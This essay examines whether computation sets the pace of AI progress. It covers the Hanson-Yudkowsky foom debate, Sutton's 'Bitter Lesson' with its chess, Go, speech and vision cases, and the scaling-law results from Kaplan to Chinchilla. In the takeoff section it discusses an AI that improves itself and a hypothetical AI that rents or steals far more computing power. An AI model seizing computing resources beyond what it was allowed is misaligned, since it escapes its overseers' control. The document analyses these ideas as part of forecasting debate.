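# The bitter lesson and scaling results as evidence that compute sets the pace of AI progress

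## The dispute over what limits AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved as computers have become faster and cheaper and as researchers have found better ways to use them. Researchers have long asked how much each matters and which holds the other back. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that in the long run, general methods that can use ever more computation beat methods that build in what people know about a problem. Within about a year, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's accuracy to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. They followed these with GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors that could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Many readers took the essay, the scaling laws and GPT-3 together as settling the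 question in favour of computation.

The question had two sides well before 2019. On the compute-paced view, the speed of AI progress depends mainly on growth in available computation, which general methods exploit. On the insight-limited view, progress depends mainly on new ideas about how to build intelligence, so the right idea could matter more than any amount of hardware. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated much of this question on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Their exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of about 700 pages. Neither man fits his side as neatly as later retellings suggest.

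### Some vocabulary

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

An algorithm is a procedure for getting from an input to a result, and two algorithms for the same job can need very different amounts of compute. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million can read from the top, which may take a million steps. They can also open the list in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about twenty steps. A reader using the slow procedure would need to work fifty thousand times faster to finish a million steps in the same time. This example illustrates the insight-limited view, though not every problem has such a shortcut.

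Most current AI systems learn. During training, a program works through examples and adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples better. The architecture is the plan that fixes how those numbers combine. (Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word more broadly, for the basic design of any thinking system.)

Hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, has risen for decades, partly because the number of transistors on a chip has tended to double about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. A project's compute is the money it spends on computation multiplied by price-performance, so it can grow because computation gets cheaper or because the project spends more.

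### Hanson: small improvements and a great deal of content

Hanson read the research on innovation as showing that progress nearly everywhere comes from many small changes, as it did when locomotives became faster and more efficient. Ideas that help with a wide range of tasks are rare, and they usually need many smaller ideas to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so he expected big, general improvements to it to be especially rare.

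Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), a short summary written after their debate that year, reports that older AI researchers tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. On this view, most successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", and new architecture deserves only a little of the credit.

Hanson's remark about hardware is the one that now sounds prophetic, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes it for that reason. He gave very little support for it and named no old method that cheaper hardware had revived. He did cite Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and an argument by Peter Norvig of Google that masses of data beat elegant theories, but he used them to support a different point, that success comes from combining many small contributions. He also didn't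 think raw computation had a strong effect on innovation in general. At the 2011 debate he observed that people had owned computers for decades without much change in the economy's growth rate. He thought good ideas, and chances to try them in the right places, were scarcer than computation.

Hanson put most weight on content. He defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as the small, modular ones, such as facts, routines, and strategies for particular jobs. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, with the subways and pipes in the right places, but hardly anyone would move there, because a city depends on the people in it and the particular things they do. He kept this view in a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he described the key to intelligence as having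 many tools, none of them fully general.

Hanson also put rough numbers on the opposing case. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together multiply it by 2^20, or about a million, which is six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Hanson guessed that a machine would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportance to overpowering the rest of the world. Yudkowsky disputed how much growth was needed. He estimated two to six orders of magnitude between the point where an AI could sustain its own improvement and the point where it had molecular nanotechnology, with more growth after that. Twenty doublings would cover that first stretch. Much of the disagreement about whether insights could be powerful enough was therefore about how much growth they had to produce.

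The emphasis on content led Hanson to Cyc, a knowledge base that people write by hand. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules. It improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that Eurisko knew too little, and turned to Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* explains that people enter a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a logical relation between Bob and engineer, and a reasoning program draws conclusions from chains of these facts. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc's size and range and expected serious AI projects to want to import it. By 2011 he had retreated a little, allowing that Cyc still did not learn fast and that Lenat might have too little content, the wrong content, or the wrong format.

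### Yudkowsky: a few deep insights

Yudkowsky thought that computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the theory was missing. In 2008 he guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, or even on one from 1996, though he called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. He reasoned that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, while a processor runs some two billion cycles, and that evolution is a poor designer. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used Moore's law to predict the supercomputers of 2008, and had expected them to match the brain. Yudkowsky granted that Moravec had predicted the hardware about right, and blamed the sad state of AI theory for the fact that those computers did not match human intelligence.

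The desktop guess covers only the computation needed to run a finished mind. It omits the computation people would need to find the design or train the mind, and this omission matters for all of the later debate.

Yudkowsky argued that more hardware helps a good algorithm a lot and a bad one hardly at all. He said he would not fear Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, even on a computer the size of the Moon. In chess, the strength of a program that searches moves by brute force grows only with the logarithm of its compute, so each equal gain in strength requires multiplying the compute again. Human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the hours they study. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what each side searches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, searched the raw tree of moves, while Kasparov searched the regularities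 of the game.

He drew a similar conclusion from biology. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human can, so he attributed most of the difference to better mental "software". He still gave hardware some role, noting that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over some five million years. He suspected that better software had made the extra tissue worth having.

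At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that there could not be a thousand missing insights, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk by his account, and has to specify the whole body as well as the brain. Counting Judea Pearl's work on causality as one insight, he compared what an encyclopedia of cognitive science showed researchers to understand with what it showed they did not, and estimated that "about ten more insights" were needed. He admitted that this estimate was intuitive and hard to quantify. Later that evening he said "one or two", but that was in answer to a question about how many insights a single project would need to pull ahead of everybody else. In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which the debate volume reprints, he expected returns on algorithms to dominate, though he could not rule out that some large agency would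 build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware.

Hanson accepted that evolution is clumsy and that much better minds are possible, but he didn't think this showed how easy the improvements are to find or how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture. He wrote that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy and still have no idea how to make a car. The genome argument has a similar gap, because the genome limits only the plan a brain starts from, and a good part of what Hanson meant by content comes later, through years of learning from other people. The claim about ten insights rests on an impression from reading an encyclopedia, which is weak evidence, though neither man had anything much better.

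During the debate, Yudkowsky described the position that people now associate with compute, but he thought it was foolish. In December 2008 he listed several ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, raise the money for a matching supercomputer, and run the best available neural networks on it. Another was to feed a machine a huge number of common-sense facts, which is more or less what Hanson hoped for from Cyc. Neither man predicted a fairly simple network that picks up general abilities from ordinary text and improves largely because its makers enlarge it. Hanson was closer to right about hardware and the value of human knowledge, but he expected people to type the knowledge in.

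### Why it matters for takeoff

Both men cared about the question because of what it implied for takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. They used "foom" to mean a very fast and local takeoff, in which an AI improves its own design, uses the better design to improve itself again, and outstrips the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky said his argument would hold just as well if this took a couple of years.

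If hardware limits AI progress, a sudden jump in capability requires new machines. Raising the money, making the chips and constructing the buildings takes months or years and is hard to hide. But the necessary machines may already exist if the limit is insight. Yudkowsky described this as a hardware overhang, in which computers are so far ahead of theory that the right program could cause a sudden leap on existing equipment.

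The connection has exceptions, and Yudkowsky and Hanson each described one. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then rents or steals ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five, before counting any help the improvements give to later ones. Hardware was holding this AI back, but it could speed up without anyone building new chips. Hanson's exception was the emulated brain, a computer model of a scanned human brain. An emulation is useless until the model is right, at which point it works as well as a person. If computing were cheap when the last scanning or modelling problem was solved, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive. In both examples,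 the size of the jump depends on how much computing power is available when the last missing piece arrives.

Hanson accepted that AI might help the world economy grow very fast. He mainly doubted that one project could leave all the others behind, which depends on how many insights are needed. A team can keep two or three big ideas secret, but thousands of small ones come from thousands of people and tend to leak. In 2011 he and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. By Hanson's count, the audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it.

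### Five things that "compute sets the pace" can mean

Yudkowsky eventually proposed that people write their positions as return-on-investment curves, so that each side could state which versions history had already falsified. The phrase "compute sets the pace" also needs to be more precise, because it can mean at least five different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

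| Name | Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Advanced AI is impossible without large amounts of compute | Equal ability on the modest computers of years ago |
| Share | Growth in compute accounts for most of the measured gains | Measurements that credit algorithms or data with more |
| Price | Falling hardware prices set the tempo | Compute that grows mainly because budgets grow |
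| Discovery | New algorithms arrive only as compute grows | Important algorithms that researchers could have found and tested on much less |
| Sufficiency | Existing methods plus more compute are enough, with no further major insight | A failure that persists as compute grows and that a new idea removes |

The claim that AI progress requires compute is the easiest to accept, but it implies little on its own. Compute limits progress only if the amount required is more than people already have. Yudkowsky could accept that a mind needs some compute because he thought a desktop computer supplied enough.

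Compute's share of AI progress can be calculated by counting factors of ten. Suppose that developers use a hundred times as much compute as before, and that better algorithms make each operation ten times as effective. The combined gain is a thousandfold, or three factors of ten. Compute contributed two of them, so its share is two thirds. That share would not show that compute caused the pace of progress, because an influx of money could have paid for both the machines and the researchers.

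The claim that falling hardware prices set the pace of AI progress is narrower than the claim that compute accounts for most of the gains, and people often confuse the two. If a company multiplies its budget by ten while chip prices stay flat, its compute grows tenfold, but investors' funding sets the pace. Hanson's remark about old methods and cheaper hardware is a claim about price, so it could be wrong even if compute accounts for most of the gains.

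The discovery claim bears on whether compute and ideas are competing explanations of AI progress. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and some ideas may prove useful only at large scale. If so, compute would be indirectly responsible for part of the progress credited to algorithms, even if that share is large. If the discovery claim is false, AI systems that do research might keep improving AI software while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. Writers on the subject now call the accelerating version of this a software intelligence explosion, and it closely resembles Yudkowsky's basement scenario.

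Sufficiency is the strongest of the five claims, and the other four do not imply it. Even if compute has been necessary, supplied most of the gains, followed the price of chips and limited how early each discovery so far could be made, human-level AI could still require an idea that nobody has had. Yudkowsky, who thought ten more insights were needed, plainly rejected sufficiency. Hanson also rejected it in 2011, because he thought that machines mostly lacked content.

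## The argument of "The Bitter Lesson" and what it leaves open

Sutton made his name in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. On 13 March 2019 he posted a short essay on what he took to be the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, lists four observations from history, names a cause, and identifies the methods that benefit. In numbered steps, the argument is:

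1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping and even holds back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.
5. The cause is the exponentially falling cost of a unit of computation. In a little more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available.
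6. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation grows.
7. So researchers should stop building in what they know, and build in only general methods by which a program can find things out for itself.

Search here means trying many possible moves or answers and working out their consequences. Learning includes trial and error as well as training on examples. Sutton accepts that a researcher could use knowledge and computation together, but he thinks that in practice, time spent on one is not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge makes a program too complicated to benefit from more computation.

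He blames the repeated mistake on a habit of treating the available computation as fixed. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more sympathetic, and describes the early researchers' choice of symbolic methods as sensible for the machines they had. These methods, which work with explicit rules and concepts, became central because computation was scarce and researchers had to simplify drastically. A traffic light similarly gives drivers a simple rule to follow because they cannot calculate the path of every nearby car.

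### Chess

Early computer chess fits Sutton's account well. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that the first programs were designed to imitate human thinking, and that in the late 1970s the program Chess 4.5 showed that raw speed might work better. Faster machines then led the field for two decades. Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, examined about 700,000 positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in its 1997 match against Kasparov, about 180 times as many.

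The last step fits less well. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won by 3.5–2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes what the team changed in between. They raised the number of chess chips from 216 to 480 and made each chip somewhat faster. But they had already judged the machine's search acceptable, and they spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. It grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed weaknesses that had shown up against Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team chose and tuned most of them by hand. Benjamin and three other grandmasters also put together an opening book of about 4,000 positions.

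Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, writes that his team put chess knowledge first and speed second. More programming could have made the search two to four times faster, but they spent the effort on knowledge. Sutton is right that Deep Blue depended on massive search, but it also depended on thousands of hand-made features, which he leaves out.

The search also depended on algorithmic ideas. In 1949 Claude Shannon outlined minimax search, in which the program assumes that each side will choose its best move and works backwards from the positions it can foresee. Alpha-beta pruning, which followed several years later, lets the program stop examining replies to a move once it finds one that refutes it. At best, the program can then search about twice as deep for the same effort, and doubling the depth squares the number of positions covered. Deep Blue looked at close to 40 billion positions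 for each move, so by Hsu's reckoning alpha-beta sped up the search by a factor of up to 40 billion. The real gain depends heavily on examining good moves first, but no speed-up from hardware comes close to it.

Alpha-beta contains almost no knowledge of chess and works for other games of the same kind, so it is a general method in Sutton's sense. It is also a good example of a deep insight, and it was decades old by 1997, when hardware and a good enough evaluation function enabled it to beat the world champion.

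### Go

Sutton says Go followed a similar pattern twenty years later. Researchers' enormous efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. He gives equal credit to self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. Learning had played little part in Deep Blue, the chess machine, so the Go program differed from it in method as well as speed.

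That program was AlphaGo, from DeepMind, Google's AI lab. It used one neural network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. It first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, appeared in October 2017 and used a single network, with no human games or handcrafted features. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. According to *Progress in AI seems to be accelerating*, a mailing-list summary of the press reports, AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 processors where an earlier version had used 48, and beat it 100 games to none. Those counts cover only the processors used during play, and training took millions of games of self-play and far more hardware.

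Go is Sutton's best case. Human knowledge of the game had helped DeepMind's earlier program, and its stronger successor did without it. But DeepMind also changed the method, and the new program played better with less computation, so hardware cannot explain all of the improvement.

### Speech recognition

Sutton's third case is a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. By his account, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used a statistical method, the hidden Markov model, with much more computation, and they won. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of unseen states, each of which can produce various sounds with different probabilities.

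Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems his group at Carnegie Mellon University built for the programme. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. Dragon, from 1974, used a Markov model. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong on average, against 69% for Hearsay-I, and ran five to ten times slower. This comparison fits Sutton's account, but the rest of the record is messier.

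But a third system, Harpy, was the one that met DARPA's targets in 1976. It misunderstood only 5% of sentences on a task with a 1,011-word vocabulary, and needed about a tenth of the computation the targets allowed. Its designer, Bruce Lowerre, explains in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), that he combined features of the two earlier systems. He kept Dragon's idea of a single network but dropped its transition probabilities, and he built in rules for how neighbouring words run together. Harpy also followed only the few most promising paths through the network. Reddy called speech one of the few areas of AI where extra knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate. His observation is nearly the opposite of the bitter lesson, though it comes from the competition that Sutton cites.

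Statistical methods did win in the end. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) credit the progress since 1976 mostly to the statistical framework, supported by computing power and huge amounts of training data. James Baker had built Dragon. Of the seven entries in their table of things nobody knew how to do in 1976, one is training data and computing resources, and the other six are mostly methods, such as ways to cope with noise and unfamiliar speakers. The number of entries is weak evidence of how much each one mattered, and many of the methods would have been useless without the data.

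The same article contains an example that supports Sutton's argument better than the one he chose. For about thirty years, researchers improved their systems by reshaping the sound spectrum before passing it to the program, although this threw information away. When deep neural networks arrived, this processing got in the way, and researchers went back to rawer spectra and let the networks learn their own features.

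### Vision

Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Sutton says that modern networks discard all this and keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. In a convolutional network, the same small filter scans every part of the image, so what the network learns about a shape in one corner also applies in the others.

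People designed convolution that way because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), posted about a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that forcing a network to learn this fact for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He gave no measurement, but if the increase were only two orders of magnitude, building in this one fact would still save as much computation as about thirteen years of Moore's law provides.

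Convolutional networks date from the 1980s. AlexNet, the one that won over most of the field in 2012, trained on two graphics cards in less than a week. As with alpha-beta search, the central idea was old. Cheap hardware and large collections of images came later. The trend since then fits Sutton's argument. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, build in fewer assumptions than convolutional networks do, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how they have become more widely used as computation has grown.

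### From "general methods win" to "compute sets the pace"

Even if Sutton is right about all four cases, it doesn't follow that compute sets the pace of AI progress. He argues against building in knowledge of a particular domain, whereas the insight-limited view is that progress depends on better ideas about general methods. Yudkowsky, like Sutton, doubted that feeding a machine common-sense facts by hand would work. Alpha-beta pruning, self-play and hidden Markov models are all products of human insight, and Sutton advises looking for more methods of that kind.

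*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that methods which scale with computation tend to beat those that depend on domain knowledge, but still argues for AI systems that specialise in particular domains. The two positions are compatible because a system can be specialised without its makers having written down what they know.

Sutton writes in the essay that building in knowledge proved counterproductive when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He doesn't discuss who found the means, how long it took or whether it could have come sooner. If progress needs both the computation and the means, its pace depends on whichever arrives later.

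On that test, the history gives some support to the view that compute sets the pace. In chess and vision, the main general ideas had existed for decades before hardware was powerful enough to make them work well. In speech, methods and machines improved together over forty years, and in Go the winning combination of learning and search was fairly new. But the test is biased because it can only detect ideas that people have already had. If a field is held back by the lack of an idea, the test can't show this until someone thinks of it.

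Of the five claims that "compute sets the pace" can mean, the essay best supports necessity, since none of the winning programs could have run on the machines of the 1950s. It contains no measurements that would settle compute's share of the gains. Sutton asserts the price claim, but Hsu remarked in 1999 that anyone willing to spend the money could build a chess machine over a hundred times faster than Deep Blue without faster chips, so budgets mattered even then. The discovery claim is the weakest, because people thought of alpha-beta and convolution long before they had the machines to exploit them fully. Sutton doesn't argue for sufficiency. He wants programs that "can discover like we can", which nobody had in 2019, and he later doubted that language models would lead to them.

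### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Seventeen months before Sutton's essay, Yudkowsky and Hanson, who had debated each other in 2008, argued over AlphaGo Zero, one of the results that support the essay. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and many specialised components to prevent any one system from improving very fast. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which a single laboratory had built, was simpler than its predecessors, and it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. In about two years, and without self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against progress that fast.

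Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more and expected others. But he argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, where the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. He therefore thought a single new tool was hardly any evidence about what a system as broad as the world economy would need. Better evidence would come from seeing how complex the broadest capable systems turn out to be. He conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

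Hanson was right that Go is narrow, with fixed rules and unlimited free practice. But he had argued that content matters a lot, and the content people had collected for this hard task turned out to be dispensable, which should have changed his view at least a little. When AI Impacts later asked what would change his mind, he named big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, and AlphaGo Zero looks like one, if only within a single game. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a different doubt about the speed of the jump, arguing that Go programming was never a competitive industry and that improvements are likely to be smaller where many companies compete.

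We can learn much less from the exchange about compute than about content. Yudkowsky credited the architecture, while Sutton would credit large-scale search and learning. Both accounts fit, because DeepMind had removed the human knowledge, improved the method and used a great deal of computation in the same program. Yudkowsky himself left the matter open, writing that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

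### Objections and replies

Brooks's argument went beyond convolution. His main complaint was that deep learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere. People still choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and they label millions of images, which he regarded as another way of building knowledge in. The networks still miss things. One mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, since people know that stop signs are red. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human effort and electricity.

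Sutton has a good answer to Brooks in defense of his own advice. Designing an architecture is work on the method of discovery, and the same design can serve for thousands of kinds of object. But Brooks's point still holds on the question of pace. If every success has needed new ingenuity, then a shortage of ingenuity could limit progress however cheap computation becomes.

Brooks also challenged the cause that Sutton named, arguing that Moore's law was slowing. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year towards twenty. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who published rough notes on the essay, agreed about the slowdown but guessed that computation per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He expected the gains to come from specialised hardware and three-dimensional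 chips. He also expected many organisations to become willing to spend millions of dollars to train a network, which would add compute even if prices stopped falling.

Nielsen's own objection was to the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and the Japanese game shogi, taught itself chess from the rules alone, as Sutton would predict. But Nielsen guessed, without claiming any evidence, that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. Sutton can accept this, because he says built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. This makes his thesis very hard to refute, because whenever a method that uses human knowledge is ahead, he can say the long run hasn't arrived yet.

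Nielsen also suspected that Sutton had selected his cases. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by deep learning, and progress in factoring large integers has come much more from mathematical understanding than from Moore's law. One could reply that these aren't AI problems, though Nielsen thought that this defines AI as whatever people find hard to program by hand. The reply seems fair for a claim about the pace of AI, but he also had examples from deep learning itself. The physicist Kyle Cranmer had told him of problems in particle physics that were close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers built in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind thought the same was true of protein folding, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies best where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This narrower version fits speech and vision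 well and explains the exceptions.

A more basic problem is that Sutton chose his four fields after he knew which methods had won in each. A fair test would count every general method that researchers tried to scale up, including failures such as Eurisko, Lenat's self-improving program, which stalled. Sutton mentions no failures, so his cases show that search and learning can produce major successes, but not how often they do.

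Even so, developments since 2019 have favored the essay's argument. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, the economist Joy Buchanan (2026) finds that its claim about scaling has held up in games and language processing. The evidence from language is strong, because current models use none of the grammatical parsers or logical forms that dominated much of AI in the late twentieth century (*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, 2025). Buchanan calls AlphaZero's success a clean natural experiment, which overstates the case because AlphaZero differed from earlier chess programs in its learning method as well as its computation.

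*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) fairly criticizes "Scale Is All You Need", a slogan that many people drew from the essay but that Sutton never wrote. The paper argues that scale is essential but cannot by itself explain recent progress or guide what researchers do next.

Forecasters who cite Sutton in support of compute tend to name other drivers of progress too. The Google DeepMind report cites his essay along with Moravec's 1998 remark that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware, then lists data and algorithmic efficiency as drivers alongside compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, quotes Sutton at length, then notes that better algorithms can meaningfully cut the computation needed for a given level of performance. The model's main input is therefore effective compute, which is the computation used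 in training multiplied by the gain from better methods.

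## What scaling laws measure and what they hold fixed

Sutton's essay contains no measurements. Ten months after it appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published some in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of one basic design and recorded how accuracy changed with model size, amount of training text and compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces regularities of this kind back to 1993, but Kaplan and colleagues named and popularized them.

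### How the curves are made

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is its average prediction error, calculated as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and measured in nats. A model with a loss of 3 nats typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and one with a loss of 2 nats about 14%.

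To make a scaling law, researchers go through these steps:

1. They fix a recipe, meaning the architecture, the source of text and the training procedure.
2. They train many models with that recipe, varying the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the number of tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token.
3. For each amount of compute, they keep the lowest loss that any of the models reached.
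4. They plot those losses against compute, with both axes logarithmic. If the points fall on a straight line, the relation is a power law, and the slope gives its exponent.
5. They extend the line to predict larger models.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found three power laws, each of which applies when other factors don't limit performance. In the first, loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.076. In the second, it is inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.095, and in the third, to efficiently allocated compute raised to the power 0.050. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude.

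With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, since 10^-0.05 is about 0.89. A loss of 3 nats would fall to 2.67, and the model's typical probability for the right token would rise from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Yudkowsky had similarly complained that brute-force chess programs gained little from large increases in compute.

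The example ignores that text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not reliably predict which name a novelist will choose next, so loss has a floor above zero, called the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their lines had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening and left the floor out of their formula.

### Chinchilla and the division of compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a large model trained on less text and a small one trained on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Their fit implied that ten times as much compute was best used on a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

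Two years later DeepMind checked the advice with larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. In another they fitted a formula to all the results:

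loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by using a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

All three methods implied that model size and training text should grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times as large. By that standard, GPT-3 should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens.

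DeepMind tested this at scale against its existing model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula above, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited training text added about 0.25, so it was limited far more by text than by parameters. DeepMind used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the formula, this change raises the loss from limited size to 0.08 nats and lowers the loss from limited text to 0.16, for a predicted net reduction of about 0.06 nats. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the subjects.

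The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored its parameters more precisely during training and split text into tokens slightly differently. In small-scale tests, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the first two changes helped by themselves. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, Chinchilla beat a model four times its size on nearly everything, and it is hard to attribute that to the optimiser.

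Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the earlier advice to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how large a step the optimiser takes. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they should have. They had also relied on much smaller models.

Two papers from 2024 attribute most of the discrepancy to other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can use. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they can be half or more of a very small model's. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate models as small as those in the OpenAI study, and left out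 the embedding parameters as OpenAI had. The best model size then appeared to grow as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported, even though DeepMind's formula implied about 0.5.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to investigate why OpenAI's result differed from Chinchilla's. They first reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. Counting the compute of the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, an opening phase with a low learning rate that had been too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, which was DeepMind's explanation for the difference, lowered it only to 0.57. They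 then dropped that change and instead tuned the optimiser for each model size, which gave 0.50, in agreement with Chinchilla.

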